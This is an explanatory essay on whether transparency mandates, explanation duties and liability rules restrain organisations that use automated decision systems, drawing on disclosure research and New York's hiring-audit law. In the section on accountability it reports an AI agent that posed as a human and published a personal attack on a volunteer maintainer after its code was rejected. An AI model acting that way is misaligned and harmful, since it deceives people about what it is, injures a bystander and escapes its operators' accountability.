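# Transparency, explanation and liability as checks on algorithmic power: what each can and cannot deliver

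## What are transparency, explanation and liability, and whose power are they meant to limit?

Banks, employers and public agencies use automated systems to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. Three kinds of legal rule are usually proposed to restrain the organisations that build and use these systems. A *transparency mandate* makes an organisation disclose facts about a system. An *explanation requirement* makes it tell a person why the system produced a particular decision. A *liability rule* decides who must pay when a system causes harm. The same proposals now extend to the companies that build the most capable AI models, whose products can affect people who have never dealt with those companies.

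Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan to replace her van. The bank licenses its scoring system from a vendor, and the system draws on repayment records from several data brokers. One broker has merged her file with that of a stranger with the same name, so the stranger's unpaid debt counts as hers. The system gives her a score of 540, below the bank's cut-off of 600, and the bank sends a refusal letter the same afternoon without anyone there having read the file.

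The vendor is the *developer*, the organisation that builds the system. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it on people. The applicant is the *affected person*, someone the system makes decisions about or can harm, whether or not she chose to use it. A bank that wrote its own scoring software would be both developer and deployer. The European Union's AI Act draws much the same distinction between "provider" and "deployer". *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains that a provider under the Act develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses it under its own authority in a professional capacity.

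A transparency mandate takes effect mainly before anyone is hurt. It might require the vendor to tell the bank what data the system relies on and how often it errs, and require the bank to tell the public that it scores applicants by machine. The AI Act, for example, requires systems it classes as high-risk to be clear enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it properly. In the loan case the regulator probably gains most, because error rates across thousands of loans can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see. The bank can compare vendors. The vendor mainly gets extra work, and perhaps a reason to improve a poor error rate before it has to publish it. The applicant gains almost nothing, because even if the vendor publishes that 2 per cent of files contain a serious error, she still cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

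An explanation requirement would help her more. Suppose the bank must give its main reason, and its letter cites an unpaid debt of €4,000 from 2023. She never had such a debt, so she now knows what to dispute. A letter that said only "credit score too low" would have been accurate but wouldn't have told her that. If she writes back, the bank learns that the record is wrong. The vendor may not, because the duty to explain falls on the bank, and the regulator won't see a pattern unless somebody collects the complaints. European law contains versions of this right to an explanation, though lawyers disagree about how far they reach.

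Without the van she misses two months of work, and under a liability rule a court could order somebody to pay for that loss. Her chances depend heavily on whether she must prove that the bank or vendor was careless (negligence) or only that the system caused her loss (strict liability). Either way, liability gives both companies a financial reason to worry about merged files and to blame each other or the broker. The regulator can learn from a public judgment if the case gets that far, but it may well not, because a lawyer could cost more than she stands to win.

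| Tool | Who owes it | What they owe | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency mandate | Developer or deployer | Facts about the system | The public, a regulator, a customer or a researcher | Mostly before harm |
| Explanation requirement | Deployer | Reasons for one decision | The affected person | At the decision |
| Liability rule | Whichever party the rule names | Payment for the loss | The injured person | After harm |

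The timings in the table are approximate. Accident reporting is a transparency requirement that applies after harm, and the prospect of paying damages can make a company careful long before anyone sues.

### Answering to someone

Advocates say all three rules promote accountability. By 2007 people used the word so loosely that the political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, likened it to a dustbin of good intentions. Bovens narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

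Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) applied his scheme to machine learning and drew from it four questions that any arrangement must settle: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. They point out that the accountable party need not be the one that did the damage. A law might make the bank answer for the broker's mistake because the bank has money or can explain what happened.

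Scholars disagree about whether accountability needs a penalty. Bovens holds that it needs the possibility of one, even if nobody ever imposes it, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone and still often secure redress. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) states that there is no accountability without a sanction. It also adds a last step that most accounts omit, in which somebody changes the AI system in response to the judgement. The same paper reports a much narrower view from Lindberg (2013), that the only penalty that belongs to accountability is the one for failing to answer properly. On Lindberg's view, a regulator that fines a bank for withholding its reasons has done all that accountability requires, even if the bank's reasons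 later reveal a disgraceful system and nobody changes it. Bovens's stricter sense is more useful for comparing legal tools, because it lets us ask what happens after the answer arrives.

By that standard, disclosure and explanation are incomplete. Bovens says transparency is not enough because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The vendor can publish its error rates without anyone examining them. An applicant who receives a letter of explanation can ask questions, but she cannot make the bank act on the answers. Liability adds consequences to the information these tools provide, and Bovens lists civil remedies among the formal ones. But a court can judge only what the parties present, so an applicant who never learns about the merged file cannot bring a case over it.

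Bovens also counts bad publicity as a consequence. His example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed under press coverage of nepotism allegations. Disclosure can therefore do harm, but the harm comes from readers, customers and journalists, if they react, rather than from the law.

### Power over people who cannot leave

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. A bank has this power over an applicant, for example, because it can seriously harm her prospects and she can do very little to affect the bank. Lazar does not think power is wrong in itself, since it can also protect the weak, but he worries that computational systems let fewer people make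 larger differences to more lives. His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Before such software, people could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. The head of the company that owns COMPAS could do it by telling engineers to adopt one definition of fairness over another. Lazar concludes that those who govern in this way owe explanations to the whole political community, separately from whatever they owe the person affected.

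Scale also increases the harm a mistake can do. A loan officer who confuses two customers harms only those two, while a scoring system that confuses people with the same name repeats the error at every bank that licenses it. The applicant cannot simply apply elsewhere, because the next bank may use the same software. She never chose the vendor and has no contract with it.

Several organisations had a hand in her refusal, which makes it hard to assign responsibility. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with it: hold the organisation responsible as a single body, hold the person at the top responsible, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens considers the last morally sounder than blaming the chief or an arbitrary member. Courts and regulators, though, often pursue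 the organisation itself, which spares them from working out which official did what. That works well inside the bank, but it does not settle how to divide responsibility between the bank, the vendor and the broker, and AI products tend to involve many such divisions. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 large model developers, searched public documents for their business relationships, and found about 9,700 organisations. That figure covers the industry rather than any one product, and it leaves out private deals, but it gives some idea of how far a search for the responsible party might have to go.

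Deployers, too, often lack information about risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and sometimes do not realise they have created a risk. It proposes keeping the deployer mainly responsible while giving suppliers a share of responsibility that reflects their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

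Cooper and colleagues describe three excuses in addition to the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, had identified all of them in 1996. First, people treat errors as "bugs" that no one could have avoided. Second, they blame the computer, as when a clerk tells an applicant that "the system" refused her. Third, software companies own the product and take the profit, while their terms of service disclaim liability for the damage it causes.

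Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further in *No One to Blame*. Drawing on 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they conclude that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They give the example of an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, that published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a programming library after the project rejected the agent's code. The agent presented itself as a human programmer, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person operating it, so there was no actor to bring before a forum. By their own account, however, their general conclusion holds only while the arrangement stays as it is. A law that made operators identify themselves, or made a bank answer for whatever its vendor supplied, would change the arrangement.

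### Chosen and unchosen opacity

People often call these systems black boxes for several distinct reasons, and *How the machine thinks* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) separates three. Companies and governments deliberately keep systems secret. Most people lack the technical training to read them. Some opacity also comes from how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates. A machine-learning model finds its own patterns in data, and Lazar notes that it may weigh billions of relations between variables, so its designers can explain in general how it works but not why it produced a given result.

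For lawmakers, the most important distinction is between secrecy and technical opacity, because a court can order a vendor to hand over a document but not an understanding that nobody has. This gives vendors a reason to present secrecy as technical opacity. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that commentators exaggerate technical opacity, since a company can report a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, including its error rates, the character of its training data and the features it uses. They are also wary of the two usual defences of secrecy: that disclosure would give away trade secrets, and that applicants would game the system once they knew its criteria. Either defence may be sincere, but it may also hide bias or poor quality, so they want regulators to treat both as claims open to rebuttal. They would also match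 the disclosure to the audience, for example by publishing error rates while showing the code only to a regulator.

The argument is based on law and economics rather than data on how often companies abuse secrecy, but the loan case fits it. The vendor's formula may be impossible for anyone to understand, but the stranger's debt is an ordinary line in a file that anyone with permission could have read. The bank also chose to use that formula when it could have bought a simpler model.

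A company can disclose a lot about a system and still choose to keep other details secret. Lazar recounts that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a technical paper of about 100 pages and a 60-page document on risks and safeguards. Neither disclosed the training data or the size of the model.

### Four results a rule can have

Whether a rule works depends on the result you want. *Compliance on paper* means that the organisation did what the text required, for example by giving a reason in the bank's letter. *Changed conduct* means that it builds or uses the system differently, perhaps by checking a debtor's date of birth before counting a debt. The applicant may care more about *redress*, which could be money, a corrected record or the loan. *Less harm* means that fewer people are wrongly refused.

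None of the four guarantees another. The bank could pay her and change nothing, if paying the occasional claim costs less than checking every file. It could drop the scoring system and hand applications to loan officers who make more mistakes. It could also fix the matching error for all future applicants and still give her nothing.

Regulators in other fields already separate some of these. An OECD study of how environmental enforcement authorities in ten member countries measure their own success distinguished better behaviour by regulated firms (an "intermediate" outcome) from better environmental conditions (the "final" one). For AI, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a disclosure rule can fail: the rule may require information that could never serve its purpose, nobody may check whether the information is accurate, or accurate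 information may change neither the developer's practices nor the public's understanding. In the paper's example of the first failure, people can learn under current rules that a training dataset contains personal information, but they don't get enough access to verify what happened to their own data.

Compliance is much easier to measure than the other three, because a researcher can often check it by visiting a website. To show that a rule reduced harm, the researcher has to estimate how many people would have been wrongly refused without it, and the bank and vendor hold most of the records needed to do that.

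## How is disclosure supposed to change a company's conduct, and has it done so in other industries?

Governments made companies publish facts about food, shares and pollution long before anyone proposed the same for AI, so researchers have had decades to study the results. The most influential account of how such laws should work is *Governance by Transparency*, the opening chapter of *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007). It describes an "action cycle" that begins when a law makes companies publish comparable facts about a product. Customers notice the facts, understand them and choose differently. Companies notice the change, work out why it happened and improve the product, which reduces the harm that prompted the law.

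Any step in this chain can fail. Even when every step works, the result is sometimes not the one lawmakers wanted. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) therefore distinguishes between a law that has effects and one that is effective, meaning that it achieves its purpose. Congress required nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. If shoppers ignore the labels, the law has no effect. If they use them to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the law has an effect but does little to prevent heart disease.

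Some invented numbers show how quickly the pressure on a company can shrink. Suppose the bank that refused the van loan has a million customers. It saves $3 million a year by doing without a department to check that the debts in a file belong to the right person, and a new law makes it publish its error rate. Half of the customers notice the figure, 40 per cent of those understand it, and 30 per cent of those can move to another bank. The number who leave is

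1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 60,000

or 6 per cent. At $20 of profit each, the bank loses $1.2 million a year and is still $1.8 million better off without the checks. It has obeyed the law in full, and the stranger's debt stays in the applicant's file.

More than 150,000 customers would have to leave before the bank lost money on the practice. Even if every customer noticed the figure, only 120,000 would leave, costing the bank $2.4 million, so publicity alone would not be enough. If every other bank uses the same scoring system, customers have no better alternative and the bank loses nothing, however clear the figure is. Shen and colleagues expect a similar problem with AI training data, because most developers collect as much of the internet as they can.

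Even a large loss won't change a company's conduct unless someone there understands the cause. Fung and colleagues imagine a cereal maker that blames falling sales of a sugary brand on a rival's advertising when shoppers want healthier food. A carmaker that understands its customers perfectly may still need three or four years to redesign a car.

### Pressure from people other than customers

Customers often put less pressure on a company after a disclosure than other groups do, and they played little part in one of the best-known successes. Since 1975 a federal law has made American banks publish data on their mortgage lending, which now include the race, sex, income and neighbourhood of borrowers. People looking for a mortgage have little use for these data, but community groups used them to build public cases against particular banks and then negotiate for better lending. Regulators used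 them too, because another law lets them consider a bank's lending record when it asks to merge. Fung and colleagues rate the system highly effective and cite research showing that banks tended to improve their lending before applying to merge. That timing suggests that much of the improvement came from the regulators' power over mergers, without which the data might have achieved far less.

A large buyer can also respond to disclosure in ways that scattered customers cannot. If a trade union arranges accounts at the invented bank for 150,000 members, it can wipe out the $3 million gain by moving them, and it can afford to pay someone to read the figures. Investors have similar power. American law has required listed companies to publish their accounts since the 1930s, and Fung and colleagues cite studies that link public reporting to cheaper capital, which gives a company its own reason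 to disclose.

Journalists can publicize the data that companies disclose, but they sometimes misinterpret it. When American factories had to report the weight of toxic chemicals they released, journalists treated weight as a measure of danger. Managers then had a reason to cut the total weight, whether or not they cut the chemicals most likely to hurt people.

Published facts help people who sue, so companies and professions have a reason to resist publishing them. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, called for hospitals to disclose errors that killed or seriously injured patients. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the last chapter of *Full Disclosure*, recounts doctors' objection that public reports could drive physicians to hide mistakes to avoid liability. The proposed disclosure law never left committee.

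Companies sometimes change their conduct before the required disclosures are published. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures came out, and food companies launched healthier lines well before nutrition labels became compulsory. Fung and colleagues attribute this to managers anticipating a public reaction. Having to collect the figures probably matters as well. A factory manager who adds up emissions for the first time may find waste worth cutting, and an environmental officer can show the total to reluctant colleagues. But a company can also lower its reported figures without reducing harm. Some manufacturers reported lower emissions because they had changed how they estimated them, and some may have switched to more toxic chemicals that they didn't have to report.

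### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

For years, the standard evidence that disclosure works came from restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display their grade, usually an A, B or C, on a card. Inspectors had already been visiting these restaurants for years and only the card was new, so the change came close to a clean test of what publicity adds.

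Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), compared inspection scores, tax records and hospital admissions before and after the introduction of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Scores rose by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5 per cent more than those with a B. Scores might have risen only because inspectors became more lenient, but hospital admissions for foodborne illness also fell by 20 per cent.

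Nearly thirty jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, went on to adopt restaurant grading. Officials or commentators cited the illness figure in 61 per cent of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader could identify for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Ho and colleagues had believed the figure themselves, and began to doubt it only while planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle.

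The original estimate compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illness with other digestive illness:

effect of the cards = (change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California) − (the same difference for other digestive illness)

This comparison works only if hospital admissions in Los Angeles and the rest of the state would have followed parallel trends without the cards. Jin and Leslie's hospital data ran from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended them to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994, during a huge salmonella outbreak across Southern California, and had been falling for years when the cards were introduced. They also applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading and found nearly the same "effect".

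They also found a flaw in the statistical model. It allowed for foodborne and other digestive illnesses moving separately in Los Angeles but assumed they moved together everywhere else. Once they removed that restriction and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared. In simulations, the original model showed an effect where none existed between 22 and 51 per cent of the time, depending on the years covered, while researchers normally aim for 5 per cent.

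In a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion for California as a whole. They accept that the decline is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, which is possible because restaurant chains cross county lines. However, the fall began four years before the cards existed, which the outbreak can explain but the cards cannot, so the health benefit is best treated as unproven.

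Nobody has overturned the findings on revenue and scores, which Ho and colleagues did not re-examine. But the rise in scores is now harder to interpret, because the illness data were supposed to rule out lenient inspectors as the explanation. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that Fung, Graham and Weil founded, reports some evidence that Los Angeles inspectors did become more lenient over time. It also reports that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Diners cared about the grades and restaurants received better ones, but the kitchens may have improved less than the grades suggest.

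### Cars, food, mines and pay

Car buyers got a similar rating after a scandal in which 271 people died in accidents involving defective Firestone tyres and top-heavy sport utility vehicles. In 2000 Congress ordered regulators to publish each model's rollover risk, which they did with a rating of one to five stars. *Governance by Transparency* reports that thirty sport utility models earned only one or two stars in 2001 and just one earned four. By 2005 only one had two stars, and twenty-four had four. There is no comparison group to show how much of this change the ratings caused. Carmakers were also responding to the scandal, stability-control technology was spreading, and regulators changed the test in 2004.

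The same chapter contrasts the stars with the reports that American water suppliers have had to send their customers under a 1996 law. These reports used technical terms, ran up to a year out of date and gave no way to compare one town with another. In Washington, DC, the supplier assured residents in its report that their water was safe while lead was entering it from old pipes. The law covered contaminants at the treatment plant but not those that entered the water afterwards.

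With food, the clearest gains have come from manufacturers. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies of labels and similar information. Consumers took in about 7 per cent less energy and 11 per cent less fat, while manufacturers cut artificial trans fat by 64 per cent and salt by 9 per cent. These recipe changes help even shoppers who never read labels. However, the trans-fat figure comes from only a handful of studies, and health campaigns were also putting pressure on manufacturers at the time.

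Disclosure rules may also be poorly enforced, as those for nutrition labels were. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, it found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later abandoned random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues cite this history to challenge calls for "nutrition labels for AI" that assume the originals work well.

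Mining is an unusually good test of whether the effect of disclosure depends on who sees it, because American regulators already published mines' safety records online when a 2010 law made listed companies repeat them in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines belonging to those companies with other mines. Safety citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, while productivity fell by about 0.9 per cent. The law had only brought existing records to investors, in a document that senior executives must sign.

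Pay reporting changed conduct too, though perhaps not as its supporters hoped. A 2006 Danish law made firms above a certain size produce pay statistics broken down by sex. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues (2022), in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, compared firms on either side of the size threshold, before and after the law. The pay gap narrowed by two percentage points, a reduction of 13 per cent. Most of that came from slower pay growth for men rather than from higher pay for women.

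### When accurate disclosure makes things worse

In 2023 an American law added sesame to the allergens that food companies must declare. Keeping a bakery free of stray sesame is expensive, while adding a little sesame flour and declaring it is cheap and legally safe. Some bakeries therefore added sesame to bread that had never contained it, which left people with sesame allergies with less to eat even though the labels were accurate. Companies had an incentive to do this because, as Shen and colleagues note, they are less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting an ingredient.

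Disclosure can also change how the person disclosing behaves. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely sent them suggestions. These averaged about $16 when advisers were paid for accurate estimates. When advisers were paid for high estimates, the average was about $20 if the payment was kept from the volunteers and about $24 if it was disclosed. Volunteers who knew about the payment discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration. The paper suggests that advisers felt free to exaggerate once the volunteers had been warned, and may have exaggerated further to offset the discount they expected. The size of the effect may differ in medicine or banking, but the experiment shows that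 a warning can leave its recipient worse off.

Report cards on surgeons can give hospitals a reason to avoid the sickest patients, because a surgeon's record improves if those patients go elsewhere. A study of report cards for heart surgery, which Ho and colleagues cite, concluded that the cards reduced overall welfare because of how hospitals selected patients.

### The case against mandated disclosure

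In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider call the technique a "spectacular failure". They argue that most people do not want to study complicated choices, and that each new notice competes with the others for their attention. A borrower taking out a federal home loan in the United States may face fifty disclosure forms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep requiring more disclosure because it costs the public budget little and offends few people. Each form may be reasonable by itself, so lawmakers rarely notice how many have accumulated.

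Supporters of disclosure reply that good design can reduce the burden, as a restaurant's hygiene grade in its window does. Ben-Shahar and Schneider once described the Los Angeles grade cards as an emblem of simplification, though they later doubted the reported drop in illness. Simple ratings do not reliably work either, however. One study of nursing-home report cards found that patients chose better-rated homes but that the effect was "minimal". A better reply is that the critique applies mainly to notices for consumers; mine owners, for example, improved safety without miners or shoppers having to read a financial report.

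*Seeing without Knowing* (Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, 2018) raises a more basic objection, that looking inside a system doesn't necessarily help anyone understand or control it, particularly when its behaviour depends on the people and institutions around it. If the public learns of bad practices and nothing changes, people may become cynical. An organisation can also bury an important fact by publishing everything. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often these things happen, but the water reports fit it well. It is also compatible with much of what *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* recommends, since that chapter calls for disclosure to complement other regulation and to be backed by fines and audits.

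### Gaming and trade secrets

Companies often say that revealing how a system works will lead people to manipulate it. Eli Talbert, a data scientist, takes this worry seriously in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026). Once borrowers learned roughly how credit scores worked, an industry emerged to raise scores without making anyone more likely to repay. Talbert considers revealing a system's criteria risky when people have strong reasons to manipulate it, can work out how their inputs affect the result, and are judged by a measure that differs from what the institution cares about.

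Under Cofone and Strandburg's stricter test, disclosure creates a serious gaming problem only if the system relies on imperfect proxies for what it should measure, people can change the relevant facts about themselves, the change is worth the effort, and it improves their score without improving their true eligibility. The van buyer cannot change her age or erase a past default. If she learns that debt counts against her and pays some off, she has become a better borrower. If she learns that the system counts credit cards and closes two unused ones the day before applying, she is gaming it. If she learns that the system has counted a stranger's debt as hers and gets it removed, she has made the bank's decision more accurate.

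In both accounts, gaming depends on a gap between the measure and its purpose. That weakens the case for secrecy, because a measure that people can game easily is probably a poor one. The bank's objection is therefore most plausible when outsiders have the most reason to inspect its system.

Trade secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, because a company may not invest in a better system if rivals can copy it for free. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this reasoning often fails. A public agency that builds its own system has already paid for it with public money and has no competitors. A private vendor may recover its costs through patents, a head start or a long exclusive contract. Cofone and Strandburg propose testing whether a claim of secrecy is sincere by having the company first publish its error rates, which do not show rivals how to build the system or applicants how to beat it. If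 the errors fell much more heavily on one group, or were mostly of one kind, the company would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. A bank, for instance, may lose much less by refusing a good borrower than by lending to a bad one, so it has little reason to fix a system that refuses too many.

Both sides therefore care a great deal about who receives the information. Talbert would give regulators and auditors the details and let qualified researchers study them under controlled access, as the US Census Bureau does with sensitive data. People the system scores would learn that a machine was involved and what general kinds of information it used. Talbert accepts that this makes decisions harder to challenge and relies on regulators who can interpret what they receive.

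Confidential disclosure also relies on regulators to act. In Washington, D.C., federal and local officials knew about the lead in the water for years but neither warned residents nor fixed the problem, so a confidential report to them would not have helped those families. Regulators may need the code, but somebody outside the agency needs enough information to notice when the agency does nothing.

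### The conditions for success

*Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* lists six conditions under which disclosure tends to work. Missing information must be a substantial cause of the problem. People must agree on how to measure improvement, and the result must be simple to communicate. Users must have the will and a real opportunity to choose differently, and companies must have a feasible way to improve. Society must also be able to accept uneven results.

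This list is plausible, but the evidence behind it is weaker than it looks. The book based it on eighteen policies, chosen partly because researchers had already studied them. Restaurant grading was the book's model case, and the illness finding was an important part of its appeal. The evidence from mines and mortgages also suggests that the fourth condition should allow for people who use the information without being at risk themselves, as long as they have some influence over the company.

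Political support matters as well, because disclosure laws often start weak. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, another chapter of the book, explains that this happens because the few companies that bear the cost of disclosure have every reason to lobby against it, while the millions of people who each gain a little seldom organise. When Congress required nutrition labels, it exempted restaurants, fast-food outlets and fresh meat, which included some of the main sources of harmful fat. The laws that improved over time usually had the support of an organised group of users or of some companies that stood to gain. Food companies with healthier products, for example, came to support a single national label.

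The sixth condition rules out some uses of disclosure. Congress banned leaded petrol when it could have labelled the pumps and left drivers to choose. With labels, children in some towns would have breathed more lead than children in others, depending on what their neighbours bought.

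## Do AI disclosure rules get obeyed, and do they change products?

AI disclosure laws are new, and much of what researchers know about them comes from one city. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers have to post the results online. Several groups looked for these audits and found very few, but it is much harder to tell how many employers are breaking the law.

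### How New York's hiring law works

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The auditor compares sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. The main figure is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

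Suppose a retailer's tool screens 200 men and 150 women, and passes 100 men and 60 women. The selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the retailer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. The published ratio might, however, be used as evidence in a lawsuit under another law.

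When a tool scores applicants instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of those are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

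The employer must also tell applicants that it uses a tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative process. But the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability, so many applicants can avoid the software only by not applying.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. They also point out that the law does not specify whether violations are counted by system, job posting or applicant, so nobody knows what breaking it would cost. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

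The biggest weakness is probably the definition of a covered tool. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers used the same software alongside an interview, one that gave the software's score 51 per cent of the weight would need an audit, while one that gave it 49 per cent would not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and applicants have no way to check.

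### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Wright and colleagues confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices across 391 employers. Even among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, they confirmed only 14 audits and 12 notices.

The students found no audit for about 95 per cent of employers, but the data don't show how many of those were breaking the law. Some might not use a tool at all. Others might use one but have decided that the law doesn't apply, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted an audit that the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, because they don't know how many have a duty to comply. Of the 26 employers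 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or fast-food chains, where the tools may be more or less common.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but employers with bad results have a reason to withhold them, and there is some evidence that they do. In a companion study, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. Some said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. One employer posted an audit with low ratios for two groups, then took it down before the students started looking. Wright and colleagues can't tell why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

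*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered a later and larger collection of 116 audits, published by November 2024, and 53 per cent of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be reconciled with the Cornell study's finding, although it looks worse. The 386 ratios in the Cornell study came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so half of all audits can contain a low ratio even when nearly every individual ratio is high.

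Neither figure tells us much about the tools, though, because the audits leave out so many people. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83 per cent of the audits were missing this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much that could matter by supposing that every unknown applicant belonged to the same group:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

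highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose 50 more people applied to the retailer without stating their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 60 ÷ 200, or 30 per cent, and its ratio to the men's rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. If all 50 were women whom the tool passed, the rate would be 55 per cent and the ratio 1.1. Under this extreme assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely to hold, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent, which still leaves a lot of doubt about documents meant to reassure people.

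Some audits had little to do with the employer that posted them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appear to have posted results from the same analysis. The law also allows test data when real data are scarce. In some audits that used test data, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, so the results can't show how the tool treats people.

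### When the state audited the city

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". When auditors posed as members of the public and rang the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

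Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and where companies had posted the results. Their firm sells audits under the law, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. They add that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the city missed most of the problems even among employers that were at least trying to comply.

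The department replied, correctly, that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But because of null compliance, it would have little evidence either way unless it investigated employers that had published nothing. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and make more use of the city's technical experts. It refused to study why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it.

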